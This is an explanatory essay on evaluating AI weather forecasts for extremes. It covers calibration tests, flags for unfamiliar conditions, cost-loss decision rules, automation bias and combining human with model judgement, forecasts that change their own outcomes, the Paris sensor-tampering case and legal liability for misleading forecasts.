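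Even a perfect result on a list of disasters would be limited evidence. A model that misses one event in seven on average would still give good warning of all 20 withheld events about 5% of the time, because $(6/7)^{20}\approx0.05$. The retrained model also differs from the one in service, because a weather agency would want its operational model trained on events such as Hurricane Sandy. The test is therefore best at exposing weaknesses in how developers build a model. It can't establish that the operational model's probabilities match how often events happen.

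### Flags for unfamiliar conditions

Nath also suggests automatic flags that would alert a human expert when the atmosphere differs greatly from anything in a model's training data. Flags based on how unusual today's weather map is could mislead the expert, because an unusual map can be easy to forecast and an ordinary one hard.

Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025), in *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, developed a flag that looks at the input $x$ and the forecast $\hat y$ together. They train a second model, a diffusion model, on past pairs of inputs and outcomes. It then estimates how likely the new pair would be in that record:

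$$\log p(x,\hat y)=\log p(x)+\log p(\hat y\mid x).$$

The first term is low when the situation is unusual, and the second is low when the forecast is unusual given that situation. Neither depends on the outcome, so a forecast can be flagged on the day it is made. The threshold is 1.5 standard deviations below the median score of a small sample of training cases (32 in the tests), and any forecast that scores lower is flagged.

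In one test, a model trained on South American humidity from 2016 to 2021 forecast humidity 12 hours ahead in other regions in 2023. Its forecasts were poor for Africa and Asia, and the method flagged all of those cases. Overall, the method correctly classified about 96% of cases as having small or large errors. In a test on simulated fluids, a flag based on the input alone failed because it gave its highest familiarity scores to a set of flows on which the forecasts had large errors.

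A slightly hotter heatwave is a much subtler change than moving a model to another continent. The boundary would also produce many false alarms. If the scores for ordinary days follow a bell curve, 6.7% of them fall more than 1.5 standard deviations below the median, so a daily forecast would trigger about 24 flags a year in familiar weather. A boundary at 3 standard deviations would cut that to about one every two years but miss more of the unfamiliar days.

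Other flags rely on the forecaster's own uncertainty or on its internal representation of the input. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither shows whether an input is new. A network may be uncertain about a familiar but ambiguous image, which causes a false alarm, or confident about something it has never seen, which then goes unflagged. In one of their tests, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks represented dogs much as it did cats, so a standard flag based on those representations detected the dogs barely better than chance.

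Their evidence comes from image classifiers, but FourCastNet showed the same weakness. The networks trained without strong storms all wrongly forecast that Hurricane Lee would weaken, so a flag based on disagreement between them would not have been triggered. Checking the forecasts against physical laws might not have helped either. Sun and colleagues tested whether wind and pressure balanced each other as they do in real cyclones. Near the storm's centre, they did not balance in forecasts from either the networks trained without strong storms or those trained on all the data.

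*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats a flag as a sign that a system may have left the operating conditions its developers defined. Any claim that the system is safe holds only within those conditions, but neither a flag nor its absence shows whether a particular forecast is right. An agency should therefore decide in advance what a flag triggers, such as a call to a specialist or a switch to the physics-based ensemble.

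### How much evidence a test needs

Suppose a forecaster says 5% on many occasions, and a city wants to know whether the true rate is higher. With stated probability $p_0$ and $n$ independent forecasts, the usual test raises the alarm if the share of events exceeds

$$p_0+1.645\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n}}.$$

A calibrated forecaster would exceed this about 5% of the time by chance. If the true rate is $p_1$, the city also wants an 80% chance of noticing. For that, the limit has to lie at least 0.84 standard errors below $p_1$, and solving for $n$ gives

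$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2.$$

| Stated probability | True rate | Independent forecasts needed | Events expected if the stated probability is right | Events expected at the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 150 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 1% | 2% | 800 | 8 | 16 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 8,000 | 8 | 16 |
| 4% | 5.9% | 740 | 30 | 44 |

It takes about 15 events to show that a risk is double the stated one, however rare the event, and more to show a smaller error. The last row corresponds to an occurrence ratio of 1.48. A city that received ten independent forecasts of 4% each summer would need 74 years to detect an error of that size.

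The obvious remedy is to combine many places, but neighbouring towns share the same weather. If the outcomes at $m$ stations have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, a day of forecasts for all of them is worth

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasts. With 40 stations and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to about two. Reaching 150 would take some 77 days on which every station had a 5% forecast, and those days would have to be far enough apart to be independent too. A supplier that advertises a test on a million grid cells may have tested its model on only a few dozen heatwaves. Buyers should ask for that second number.

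### When a probability justifies acting

Suppose protection costs $C$ and would prevent a loss $L$ if the event happened. Acting costs $C$ whatever the weather. Not acting costs $L$ with probability $p$, so its expected cost is $pL$. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when

$$pL>C,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{C}{L}.$$

Under the cost-loss rule, an owner should pay for protection when the probability of a loss exceeds the cost of protection divided by the size of the loss. If it costs 10,000 to protect a site against a loss of 200,000, the threshold is 5%. At a stated probability of 4%, the expected loss is 8,000, so the owner should do nothing. But if such events happen 1.48 times as often as forecast, the true probability is about 5.9% and the expected loss is 11,840. The owner should then protect the site, because doing nothing costs 1,840 more on average.

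Protection is rarely complete. If acting prevented only 60% of the loss, it would save 120,000 when the event happened, and the threshold would rise to 8.3%. In general, the threshold is $a/(a+b)$, where $a$ is the cost of acting when nothing happens and $b$ is the net saving from acting when the event happens. In the example with complete protection, $a$ is 10,000 and $b$ is 190,000, which again gives 5%. Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues proved in *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration* (2021) that whenever the costs of two actions depend only on whether an outcome passes a fixed level, the choice between them reduces to a probability threshold of this kind.

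The owner needs to know how often the event followed forecasts near 4%, at that site or at similar ones, and shouldn't just multiply every forecast by 1.48. That ratio is an average over all of one ensemble's forecasts of record heat. Much of the shortfall came from days when no member reached the record, and multiplying zero by 1.48 still gives zero. The correction can also be in the wrong direction. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that ECMWF's physics-based ensemble forecast too many large-margin heat records, though they used a coarser grid and a different dataset as truth.

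The costs also determine which errors matter most. In the example, failing to protect before a disaster wastes 190,000 and protecting needlessly wastes 10,000, so a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Standard scores don't account for this difference. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines a version of squared error designed to concentrate on extremes. With a threshold of 40°C, a forecast of 39°C before a day of 41°C gets a penalty of 1, while a forecast of 41°C before a day of 39°C gets a penalty of 3. Because the false alarm counts three times as much as the miss, the site's owner could easily choose the wrong model by using this score.

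Biegert and colleagues compared ECMWF's HRES with three AI models that give single forecasts, using record-breaking weather in 2022. HRES tended to do better on scores that counted only the records that occurred, and the AI models generally did better on scores that also penalised false alarms. The AI models' errors were mostly misses, while HRES's were mostly false alarms. The owner could avoid many of the misses by correcting an AI model's forecasts or acting on them at a lower temperature, because most of the difference between HRES and the AI models came from miscalibration and little from the ability to tell dangerous days from safe ones.

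### Decision calibration

A user who follows the cost-loss rule also wants to know what it will cost over a year. That takes decision calibration, or agreement between expected and actual cost:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[c(a^*,\hat Y)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[c(a^*,Y)\bigr].$$

Here $a^*$ is the action with the lowest expected cost under the forecast, $\hat Y$ is an outcome drawn from the forecast, and $Y$ is the real outcome. The cost gap is the difference between the two sides.

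A forecaster can get the total number of events right and still leave a gap between expected and actual cost. Suppose it gives the site a 4% chance of damage on 100 days and an 8% chance on another 100. These probabilities add up to 12 expected events, and 12 happen, so the occurrence ratio is 1. But 8 of them fall on the 4% days and 4 on the 8% days. The owner protects the site only on the 8% days and expects a total cost of 1.8 million. The actual cost is 2.6 million, more than the 2 million cost of protecting the site every day.

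Sahoo and colleagues identified the condition that prevents this. The forecasts must be calibrated separately on the occasions when the user acts and on those when the user doesn't, for every threshold a user might use. Their method repeatedly finds the threshold with the largest error and recalibrates the forecasts on each side of it. On hospital data, the average cost of scheduling decisions was then close to what the forecasts had predicted, though individual decisions can still turn out badly.

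Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Evaluating Weather Forecasts from a Decision Maker's Perspective*, used decision calibration to compare two leading weather models, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and the generative model ArchesWeatherGen. They used 50-member forecasts from each model for Europe in 2021 and invented simple cost functions for three tasks: protecting crops from frost, protecting people from heat, and promising power from offshore wind farms.

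The two models had about the same CRPS on temperature, but which one was better depended on the task. In the frost task, ArchesWeatherGen had the smaller cost gap for plants that die only in severe cold, but its advantage shrank or reversed for more sensitive plants. In the heat task, it did better at high temperature thresholds, and better around the Mediterranean than in central Europe. Its day-ahead wind forecasts had a slightly worse CRPS, but wind farms' decisions based on them cost slightly less. The gap was also smaller when the penalty for a shortfall was high.

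Raeth and Ludwig took the absolute difference between expected and actual cost on each occasion and then averaged these gaps, because averaging first can hide bad individual forecasts. But by this measure, even a forecaster that gives the true risk has a large gap. If the site's true risk is 4%, a correct forecast leads the owner to expect a loss of 8,000 a day. The actual loss is zero on most days and 200,000 on a few, so the average gap is 15,360. A forecaster that always said zero would have an average gap of only 8,000. The measure therefore rewards forecasters for ignoring rare losses, which is the flaw in absolute error described earlier. A user should average the expected and actual costs over many similar occasions before comparing them.

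The main finding probably still holds, because the costs incurred don't have this flaw and showed similar though weaker patterns in the frost and heat tasks. But the study covers one year and scored each model against a different weather record. It is good evidence that users should test models on their own decisions, but weaker evidence about which model a farmer in Spain should use.

### When the probability itself is in doubt

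After all this testing, a user may have only a rough idea of the true probability. Suppose the site has received 150 independent forecasts of 4%, and damage followed 9 of them. The observed rate is 6%, but the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 11%, and the decision should be based on that range.

If the whole range lies on one side of the threshold, the decision is clear. If the range had been 1% to 3%, the owner could reasonably have done nothing. A range that includes 5% doesn't settle the decision, but it does show that more evidence would be worth paying for. Reducing the range to a single best estimate would hide this, and two advisers with the same data could choose different estimates.

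One response is to use a worst-case rule and choose the action with the lowest expected cost under the least favourable probability in the range. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave this rule its standard justification in 1989. At 11%, doing nothing has an expected cost of 22,000 and protection costs 10,000, so the owner protects the site. The case for the rule is strongest when nobody can say which part of the range is more plausible and the user won't get many chances to learn.

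The objection to this rule is that it can be far too costly. Suppose the range is 0.5% to 8% and the true risk is 2%. Under the rule, the owner still acts, which costs 1 million over 100 such days. Doing nothing would have cost 400,000 on average. The less anyone knows, the wider the range and the more the owner spends, so the rule can justify almost any precaution on the basis of ignorance alone.

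Defenders can reply that an average over 100 days means little to a business that wouldn't survive the first disaster. That is true, but it is partly an argument about the size of $L$. If losing 200,000 would close a clinic, the true cost $L$ is much more than 200,000, and the ordinary cost-loss rule would already give a lower threshold. A better reply is that the user can limit the range to probabilities that are reasonably plausible given the evidence, and narrow it as outcomes arrive.

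A milder rule minimises the largest possible regret, which is the extra cost compared with the best choice in hindsight about the probability. If the range runs from $p_{\text{low}}$ to $p_{\text{high}}$, the largest regret from acting is $C-p_{\text{low}}L$ and the largest regret from not acting is $p_{\text{high}}L-C$. The rule says to act when

$$\frac{p_{\text{low}}+p_{\text{high}}}{2}>\frac{C}{L}.$$

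The owner acts when the range is 3% to 11%, because its midpoint is 7%, but not when the range is 0.5% to 8%, because its midpoint is 4.25%. Using the midpoint avoids much of the waste, but it leaves the owner unprotected if the true probability is at the top of the second range, where doing nothing would cost an extra 6,000 a day. This method suits losses that the owner could absorb.

**Distributionally robust optimisation.** This applies the worst-case idea to a whole forecast distribution. The user picks the action with the lowest expected cost under the worst distribution $Q$ within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the forecast $F$:

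$$\min_a\;\max_{Q:\,D(Q,F)\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim Q}\bigl[c(a,Y)\bigr].$$

One common distance $D$ is the average amount the ensemble's members must move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose one member of 50 has Paris reaching 40°C, and the next hottest four are at 39.5, 39, 38.5 and 38°C. Moving those four up to 40°C takes 5°C in total, or 0.1°C per member. An allowance of only 0.1°C therefore raises the worst-case probability of reaching 40°C from 2% to 10%.

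The method handles decisions with many options, such as how much power to promise, and it requires the user to state how wrong the forecast might be. But the worst-case distribution can be implausible. In the earlier example, the forecast for Paris centred on 36°C when the true centre was 38°C. An allowance of 2°C matches that error, but the worst case it permits has about a two-thirds chance of 40°C or above, when the true chance was 16%. A city that followed this rule would open shelters through much of the summer.

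The remedy is to allow only plausible kinds of error. If the whole ensemble can shift by up to 2°C but can't change shape, the worst case is 16%, which is exactly right in this example. The user can also calculate how large an error would change the decision. With a threshold of 5%, an error of 0.7°C would change it for Paris. An official may not know the right allowance, but a local test can show whether the forecasts have often been 0.7°C too cool. Past errors can't set a safe limit for unprecedented conditions, so the allowance should be larger when a flag has gone off.

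**Robust decision making.** For plans that last decades, there may be no forecast distribution good enough to start from. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed robust decision making for such cases. Analysts start with a proposed plan, test it against many possible futures, identify the conditions in which it fails and then revise it. Suppose a city is comparing plans for coping with heat over the next 20 years, with these total costs in millions.

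| Plan | Mild warming | Severe warming | Severe warming with power cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidise home air conditioning | 10 | 20 | 90 |
| Build cooling centres with generators | 25 | 30 | 35 |
| Subsidise air conditioning and put generators in some schools | 14 | 24 | 45 |

The analysts would start with the first two plans, notice that the first fails only in a power cut, and design the third to fix that weakness. The third plan costs 4 million more than the first in two of the futures and saves 45 million in the other, severe warming with power cuts. It is therefore the better of the two if the chance of that future is above about 8%. People who disagree on the exact probability may well agree on whether it is above 8%.

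The method is too slow for tomorrow's heat alert and, like a worst-case analysis, protects only against futures that somebody thought to include. Generative models could help by producing others. *Extremes on Rewind* (2026) describes a model that produced a thousand 66-hour weather sequences all ending in the same disaster, such as Hurricane Ian or the Pacific Northwest heatwave of 2021. An emergency planner could check an evacuation plan against each of them. Some of the sequences may be physically unrealistic, so a meteorologist would have to review those in which the plan fails before the city paid to change it. The share of sequences in which the plan fails isn't its probability of failure, because every sequence assumes that the disaster happens.

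## What goes wrong between the forecast and the person who acts on it?

Even a well-calibrated probability is useful only if the person who receives it gives it the right weight. Meteorologists in Pittsburgh gave one too little weight in May 2024, but experiments show that people often rely too much on a computer's advice. Acting on a forecast can also change what happens next, which makes it hard to tell afterwards whether the forecast was accurate.

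### The tornado forecast that meteorologists dismissed

Public Source, a nonprofit newsroom in Pittsburgh, reports that in May 2024 an AI model called Nadocast gave a 3–5% chance of tornadoes southwest of the city two days ahead. Nadocast learns to turn the output of physics-based ensembles into probabilities of tornadoes, hail and severe wind. Matthew Kramar, science and operations officer at the city's National Weather Service office, and his colleagues looked at the underlying weather data, saw nothing worrying and concluded that the model was wrong. Three tornadoes struck on 11 May, and at least five more struck on 17 May after another low-probability forecast.

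Kramar says that a 3% chance, which sounds negligible, was hundreds of times the average. It was far too low to justify clearing a stadium, but probably high enough to justify an inexpensive measure such as an extra shift. Forecasters can lose this distinction when they turn numbers into words. Harvard Kennedy School (2026) reports that the psychologist Philip Tetlock noted at a conference that "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80%.

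Kramar now finishes his own analysis before he looks at an AI forecast. If the two disagree, he tries to find out why. On 29 April 2026, when the atmosphere closely resembled that of May 2024, the office had six people on duty instead of the two usual on a quiet day. The day was a couple of degrees cooler than predicted, and there were no tornadoes.

Neither outcome shows whether Nadocast's probabilities are right. The 2024 case drew attention because tornadoes followed, which is the selection problem described earlier. Even a full record of similar days might not be enough to tell. Suppose Nadocast gave a 4% chance on 50 days and tornadoes came on two of them, as forecast. If the true chance had been only 2%, there would still have been a 26% chance of two or more tornado days. Kramar thinks the office should probably have issued some kind of alert, but that judgement was made in hindsight.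 If 4% was right, 24 out of 25 such alerts would have been false alarms.

### Why people trust a forecast too much

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's output instead of checking for oneself. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in 1999 with a simulated flight task, in which some participants had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out a problem, its users missed it about 41% of the time, while people without the aid missed about 3%. When the aid recommended something wrong, users followed it about 65% of the time, even though reliable instruments in front of them showed it was wrong.

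A forecaster in a weather office could make both mistakes, overlooking a storm because the model gave no sign of it or issuing a warning that the radar doesn't support. The participants were students, not professional pilots, so the exact rates may not apply to experienced forecasters.

Detail can also make a forecast more convincing than it should be. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of US-Soviet relations that year. The second event can't be more likely, because it includes the first. Yet the typical estimate was 0.47% for the second and 0.14% for the first. The invasion made the story easier to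 believe because it supplied a reason for the break.

Generative forecasters can produce many detailed scenarios. An official who sees an animation of one member of a 50-member ensemble, with a storm track and a time of landfall, may well give it more weight than the 2% it should get.

In experiments that Gagan Bansal and colleagues published in 2021, people judged product reviews and answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. Adding an explanation made them more likely to accept the advice, whether or not it was correct. A language model's fluent explanation of why a ceasefire will hold is no evidence that its 90% forecasts come true 90% of the time.

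### When people and AI do better together

Combining the model's judgement with a person's can make the result worse, although it is the obvious safeguard. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked people and language models to rank 30 technology ventures by how much money they would raise on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Everyone worked from the same anonymous 500-word summaries, and the researchers registered all the predictions while fundraising was still open, so the answers could not have leaked. The human forecasters were 346 managers, who each compared a few pairs of ventures, and three investors with MBA training, who each ranked all 30.

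| Ranking | Correlation with the true ranking |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 |
| The best investor | 0.45 |
| The managers' combined judgement | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with the best investor | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with GPT-5 Mini | 0.77 |

Adding the best investor's judgement to the best model lowered its accuracy from 0.74 to 0.67, but with only 30 ventures, a drop of that size could easily be chance. Csaszar and colleagues also identified the best model from these same results, which a firm choosing in advance could not have done. The models averaged about 0.51, so a firm that picked an ordinary one would have done little better than the best investor. The managers did badly on the full ranking, but their five favourites raised 85% as much as the true top five, compared with 50% for the best investor's five. The managers' judgement was therefore more useful than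 the best investor's to someone who could fund only five ventures.

A simple calculation shows why an equal mixture can be worse than the model alone. Let the model's errors have standard deviation $\sigma_m$, the person's $\sigma_h$, and their correlation be $\rho$. If the person's forecast gets weight $w$, the error variance of the mixture is

$$(1-w)^2\sigma_m^2+w^2\sigma_h^2+2w(1-w)\rho\,\sigma_m\sigma_h.$$

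Suppose the person's errors are twice as large as the model's and unrelated to them. Weighting the two forecasts equally raises the error variance to 1.25 times the model's, but giving the person a 20% weight cuts it to 0.8 times. The person still knows something the model doesn't, so including their forecast helps if its weight is small enough. The Kickstarter study weighted the investor and the model equally, so it doesn't rule out a gain from giving the investor less weight.

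In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve performance when the people were better than the AI at the task and to reduce it when the AI was better. Knowledge at Wharton describes an earlier forecasting study, done when human crowds still outperformed AI, in which human input improved AI forecasts by 17–28%.

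Even flawed advice can make people's forecasts more accurate. In *AI-augmented predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) gave people either a good assistant or one designed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. Both improved accuracy by roughly a quarter compared with a weaker model that offered no numerical forecasts. But the test had only six questions, far too few to show how overconfident advice affects judgements of rare events.

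The outcome also depends on the user's skill and the tool's design. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot using the prediction market Polymarket in which the value of working with AI depended on a specific, measurable kind of human skill. Csaszar and colleagues cite another 2026 experiment in which an AI assistant's design determined whether users questioned its advice or handed it the task.

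### Should a person take the final decision?

Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, wants predictive tools to inform her up to the point of decision, and a responsible human to make the decision. The Kickstarter result is weak evidence against her view because no investor saw the model's ranking. It tested the averaging of separate forecasts, not a person's review of a model's forecast. A decision also depends on more than a probability. An official deciding whether to cancel a concert must weigh the cancellation against possible deaths, and may know that the power is out in half the city.

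The evidence counts against letting people adjust a probability just because it feels wrong. The effect of overruling a model depends on who is right when the person and the model disagree. Suppose an official and a model agree on 80 of 100 decisions, and the model is right in 12 of the other 20. If the official always prevails, four fewer decisions will be correct than if the model always does. If the official overrules the model only when holding information it lacks, such as knowledge of a broken sensor, overruling could easily increase the number of correct decisions.

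An agency can find out whether people's changes improve its forecasts only if it records the original probability, the change and the reason for it, and later scores both versions. A person who approves everything adds no protection, and automation bias makes this likely when people review hundreds of forecasts a day with little time for each. The case for a human decision is therefore strongest where the person has time, separate information and the authority to say no.

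### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Forecasts are harder to score when people respond to them. Suppose that on certain hot days a city has a 40% chance of more than 20 heat deaths if its cooling shelters stay closed, and a 10% chance if they open. The city opens them whenever the forecast chance is 20% or more. If a forecaster announces 40% on 100 such days, the city opens the shelters every time, and about 10 of those days have more than 20 deaths. The occurrence ratio, which divides the observed number of such days by the 40 forecast, is about 0.25. The forecaster seems to have exaggerated the risk because the city acted on the warnings and reduced it.

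If the forecaster responds by cutting the forecast to 10%, the shelters stay closed and 40 bad days follow, so the occurrence ratio is now 4. No forecast would be calibrated, since a forecast of 20% or more leads to a rate of 10%, and any lower forecast leads to a rate of 40%. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave the name "performative prediction" to the study of forecasts that influence the outcomes they are meant to predict.

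If people respond gradually, a calibrated forecast can exist. Suppose the true chance of a bad day after an announcement of $p$ is

$$q(p)=0.4-0.6p.$$

The forecast and the true chance are equal at $p=0.25$, so a forecast of 25% comes true 25% of the time, but it no longer gets the best expected Brier score. A forecaster who announces 32% lowers the true chance to about 21% and has an expected score of 0.177, against 0.188 for the calibrated forecast. A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts only when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome.

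Forecasts can also help cause the events they predict. For example, a bank might have a 2% chance of failing if nobody predicts trouble, but every 10 points of forecast probability might scare away enough depositors to add 8 points to the risk. The only calibrated forecast would then be 10%, and its record would look perfect even though the forecast itself caused 8 of those 10 points.

One remedy is to forecast the hazard separately from the harm. Opening a shelter doesn't change the temperature, so a city can check its temperature forecasts as usual. The forecaster can then give one probability of deaths if the shelters open and another if they stay closed. The city can check only one of the two on any given day, but nobody would mistake a successful response for a bad forecast.

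The public has no such record. In the example with the 40% announcement, residents see 90 warned days without a disaster. The shelters prevented disasters on about 30 of those days, and the other 60 would have passed without one anyway, but nobody can tell which days were which. Residents who conclude that the city exaggerates may stay home next time, and the shelters will then prevent fewer disasters.

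Tornado warnings differ because no warning can stop a tornado. Paul Markowski, a meteorologist at Penn State, told Pittsburgh's Public Source that about 80% of them are false alarms for the people who receive them. These false alarms seem to do harm. In a 2009 study of US tornadoes, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found more deaths and injuries where recent warnings had more often been false, even after allowing for the strength of the storms. AI could reduce false alarms by narrowing the area warned, but it could also increase them if offices issue a public alert for every 4% forecast rather than just adding staff.

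### When someone profits from a false reading

In April 2026 somebody appears to have tampered with temperature readings from a weather station at Charles de Gaulle Airport. Polymarket used that station alone to settle bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris. On the evening of 15 April, the temperature recorded there rose from 16.9 to 21.9°C in 12 minutes while the humidity fell abruptly, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). A smaller jump had occurred on 6 April, and both jumps set the high for their day.

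Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim (2026), in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, reported for CNN that one user won $14,000 on the first day and another bet won $20,000 on the second, drawing on earlier reporting by the French broadcaster BFMTV. Bets on the two days' temperatures totaled about $1.4 million. Members of Infoclimat, an association of weather enthusiasts, noticed the readings, as did Ruben Hallali, who runs a weather-risk company. France's weather service, Météo-France, then filed a complaint for tampering with an automated data system.

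Investigators have not confirmed who did it or how. Online theories include a hairdryer and a lighter. The sensor would have been easy to reach. Clubic's *L’arnaque la plus improbable de 2026* (2026), citing a visit by Le Monde, describes it as beside a public road, behind a one-metre fence, with no camera covering it. *France investigates temperature spikes that led to big payouts on Polymarket*, a New York Times report in The Spokesman-Review, quotes prosecutors as saying that nobody had filed a complaint against Polymarket.

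The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) recounts that in the 1920s gamblers were already offering US weather officials up to $1,000 to falsify temperature records. Airports also use these readings for take-offs and landings, and forecasters use them to start, correct and score their models. A falsely high reading would make a correct forecast count as a miss, and the online correction described earlier would then make the next few intervals slightly too wide.

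A false jump at one weather station does little harm and is fairly easy to spot, because neighbouring stations don't show it. Small changes at many stations would be much harder to detect. The risk may grow if developers succeed in forecasting directly from raw observations, without the step in which weather centres now compare each reading with a physics-based estimate. People may also try to manipulate news stories, which language-model forecasters use as input. Insurance Journal also reports an Israeli journalist's claim that Polymarket users pressed him to change a story about missile strikes.

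Polymarket switched its Paris bets to Le Bourget, another airport, on 19 April, but each bet still depended on one thermometer. If the bets had settled on the median of three stations, a cheat would have had to heat two thermometers at once. *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity* (Mamudi, 2026) reports that in July France's gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block the site, though nothing public ties the order to the original sensor.

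## Who is legally answerable when a forecast misleads?

Most misleading forecasts involve no crime, such as heating a thermometer to win a bet, and often no carelessness either. The people they harm have rarely won in court. In the United States the government is largely immune from such claims, and a private forecaster usually has to pay only if it broke a contract or was careless. European Union rules that apply from 9 December 2026 treat software as a product, which should make it easier to claim against the company behind a model. The main precedents concern a weather buoy, aeronautical charts and a book about mushrooms, so applying them to a generative forecaster takes some guesswork.

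### Government forecasters

On Friday 21 November 1980, two lobster boats, the Sea Fever and the Fairwind, left Hyannis, Massachusetts, after the National Weather Service predicted good weather. The 5 a.m. broadcast on Saturday included a gale warning, but the gale had already reached the boats, and its direction made it impossible to turn back. Winds later passed 70 knots. The Fairwind sank and three of its crew drowned, as did a man who went overboard from the Sea Fever.

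Wind readings from a weather buoy near the fishing grounds had been erratic since September, so forecasters were no longer receiving them. The dead fishermen's families sued, arguing that good readings would have revealed the storm in time, and a trial judge agreed. The US Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (1986) sets out his reasoning, which followed the three parts of a negligence claim. He found that the government owed the fishermen reasonable care because they relied on its forecasts, and that it breached that duty by leaving the buoy unrepaired to await a replacement due in January. He also found that the breach contributed to the deaths, since a captain testified that a storm warning would have made him turn back. Klein (2003), in *Someone to Blame*, gives the award as $1.25 million.

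An appeals court overturned the ruling. In *Brown v. United States*, Aldrich (1986), writing for the court, assumed for the sake of argument that leaving the buoy unrepaired had been careless, but held that the families still could not recover damages. People can sue the US government only where it has consented, and it has not consented to claims about how an agency uses its discretion, even when the agency abuses it. Deciding how much to spend on buoys falls within that discretion. Aldrich reasoned that if one judge could find it negligent not to repair a buoy, others could demand extra buoys, faster computers or more staff. Because forecasts fail so often, he saw no limit to what this could cost the public.

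Aldrich had to distinguish a 1955 Supreme Court case about a lighthouse whose light had gone out. The government had no duty to provide the lighthouse, but once it advertised the light to sailors, it had to take care to keep it lit. The forecast was different because the fishermen had received a prediction, which draws on many sources of information, and nobody had told them that the buoy was reporting the wind.

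By the same reasoning, a federal agency's decision to use an AI model instead of a physics-based one, or to skip a local correction, would almost certainly count as discretion. A false statement of fact, such as a bulletin giving the wrong current level for a river whose gauge had failed, might not. But the injured person would still face an obstacle, because the government hasn't consented to misrepresentation claims either.

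Immunity can also fail if the agency had no discretion. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that an official has no discretion where a rule prescribes a specific course of action. A forecaster who ignored a binding instruction to issue a warning when the probability reached 5% would therefore be easier to sue than one who had no instruction. This gives agencies a reason to keep their thresholds vague.

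A 1928 flood-control act also shields the United States from all liability for flood damage. In *National Mfg. Co. v. United States* (1954), the Eighth Circuit relied on that act to reject claims by property owners who blamed negligent river forecasts for their losses in the Kansas River flood of 1951.

The government doesn't always win lawsuits over forecasts. Baum's *Legal Implications of Forecasting* describes a case in which a court held that air traffic controllers owe pilots accurate and complete weather information. Pilots have to follow the controllers' directions and can't get the information themselves. A town that receives one forecast among several has a weaker claim.

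A claimant who gets past immunity has to show that the forecaster prepared the forecast carelessly and that the carelessness caused the harm. Klein quotes one court as holding that an erroneous forecast, "standing alone", is no evidence of fault. Whitney Bartie, who lost his wife and children to Hurricane Audrey in 1957, failed on both points at trial, and the Fifth Circuit upheld those findings in *Bartie v. United States* (1964). In the trial court (*Bartie v. United States*, Western District of Louisiana, 1963), the government had also argued that Bartie was himself negligent because he stayed at home after a warning.

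### Private forecasters

Companies have no such immunity, but their duty to the public is limited. *Bad Weather?* (Klein and Pielke, 2002) reviews the few published US decisions. In one case, a man drowned off Florida in 1997 when a storm threw him from his boat. He had watched The Weather Channel the day before, and it had predicted no bad weather. His estate sued the channel for $10 million, and the court dismissed the case. The court held that a broadcaster does not owe a duty of care to everyone who watches, and the man had no contract with the channel.

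A paying client is better placed to recover losses, though Klein and Pielke found no published decision on whether a client could do so over an inaccurate forecast. They reasoned instead from other professions that make predictions. A psychiatrist who releases a patient, for example, isn't liable just because the patient later hurts someone, but has to use the care that other psychiatrists would. A forecaster's client would likewise have to prove that the work fell below the normal professional standard, and that relying on it was a substantial cause of the loss. Klein's examples of substandard work include using instruments known to be faulty and running untested software with serious errors.

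What counts as normal care with an AI model is less settled. Selling a model for flood warnings without testing it on floods would plausibly be a failure of care. An expert witness might cite *Practical Guidelines on Ethical Machine Learning* (Schmidt, Fink and Benn-Maksimovic, 2026), which advises developers of AI weather models in a project run partly by ECMWF. The guidelines require comparison with physics-based models and recommend documenting known biases in the training data where these could affect flood warnings. They aren't law, but a company that had done neither would find it harder to show that it had been careful.

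Following common practice isn't always a defence. In 1932 a US appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a gale, because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tugs had them at the time, but the judge, Learned Hand, reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. By that reasoning, a power company could one day be negligent for ignoring an AI forecast that was clearly better than the one it used.

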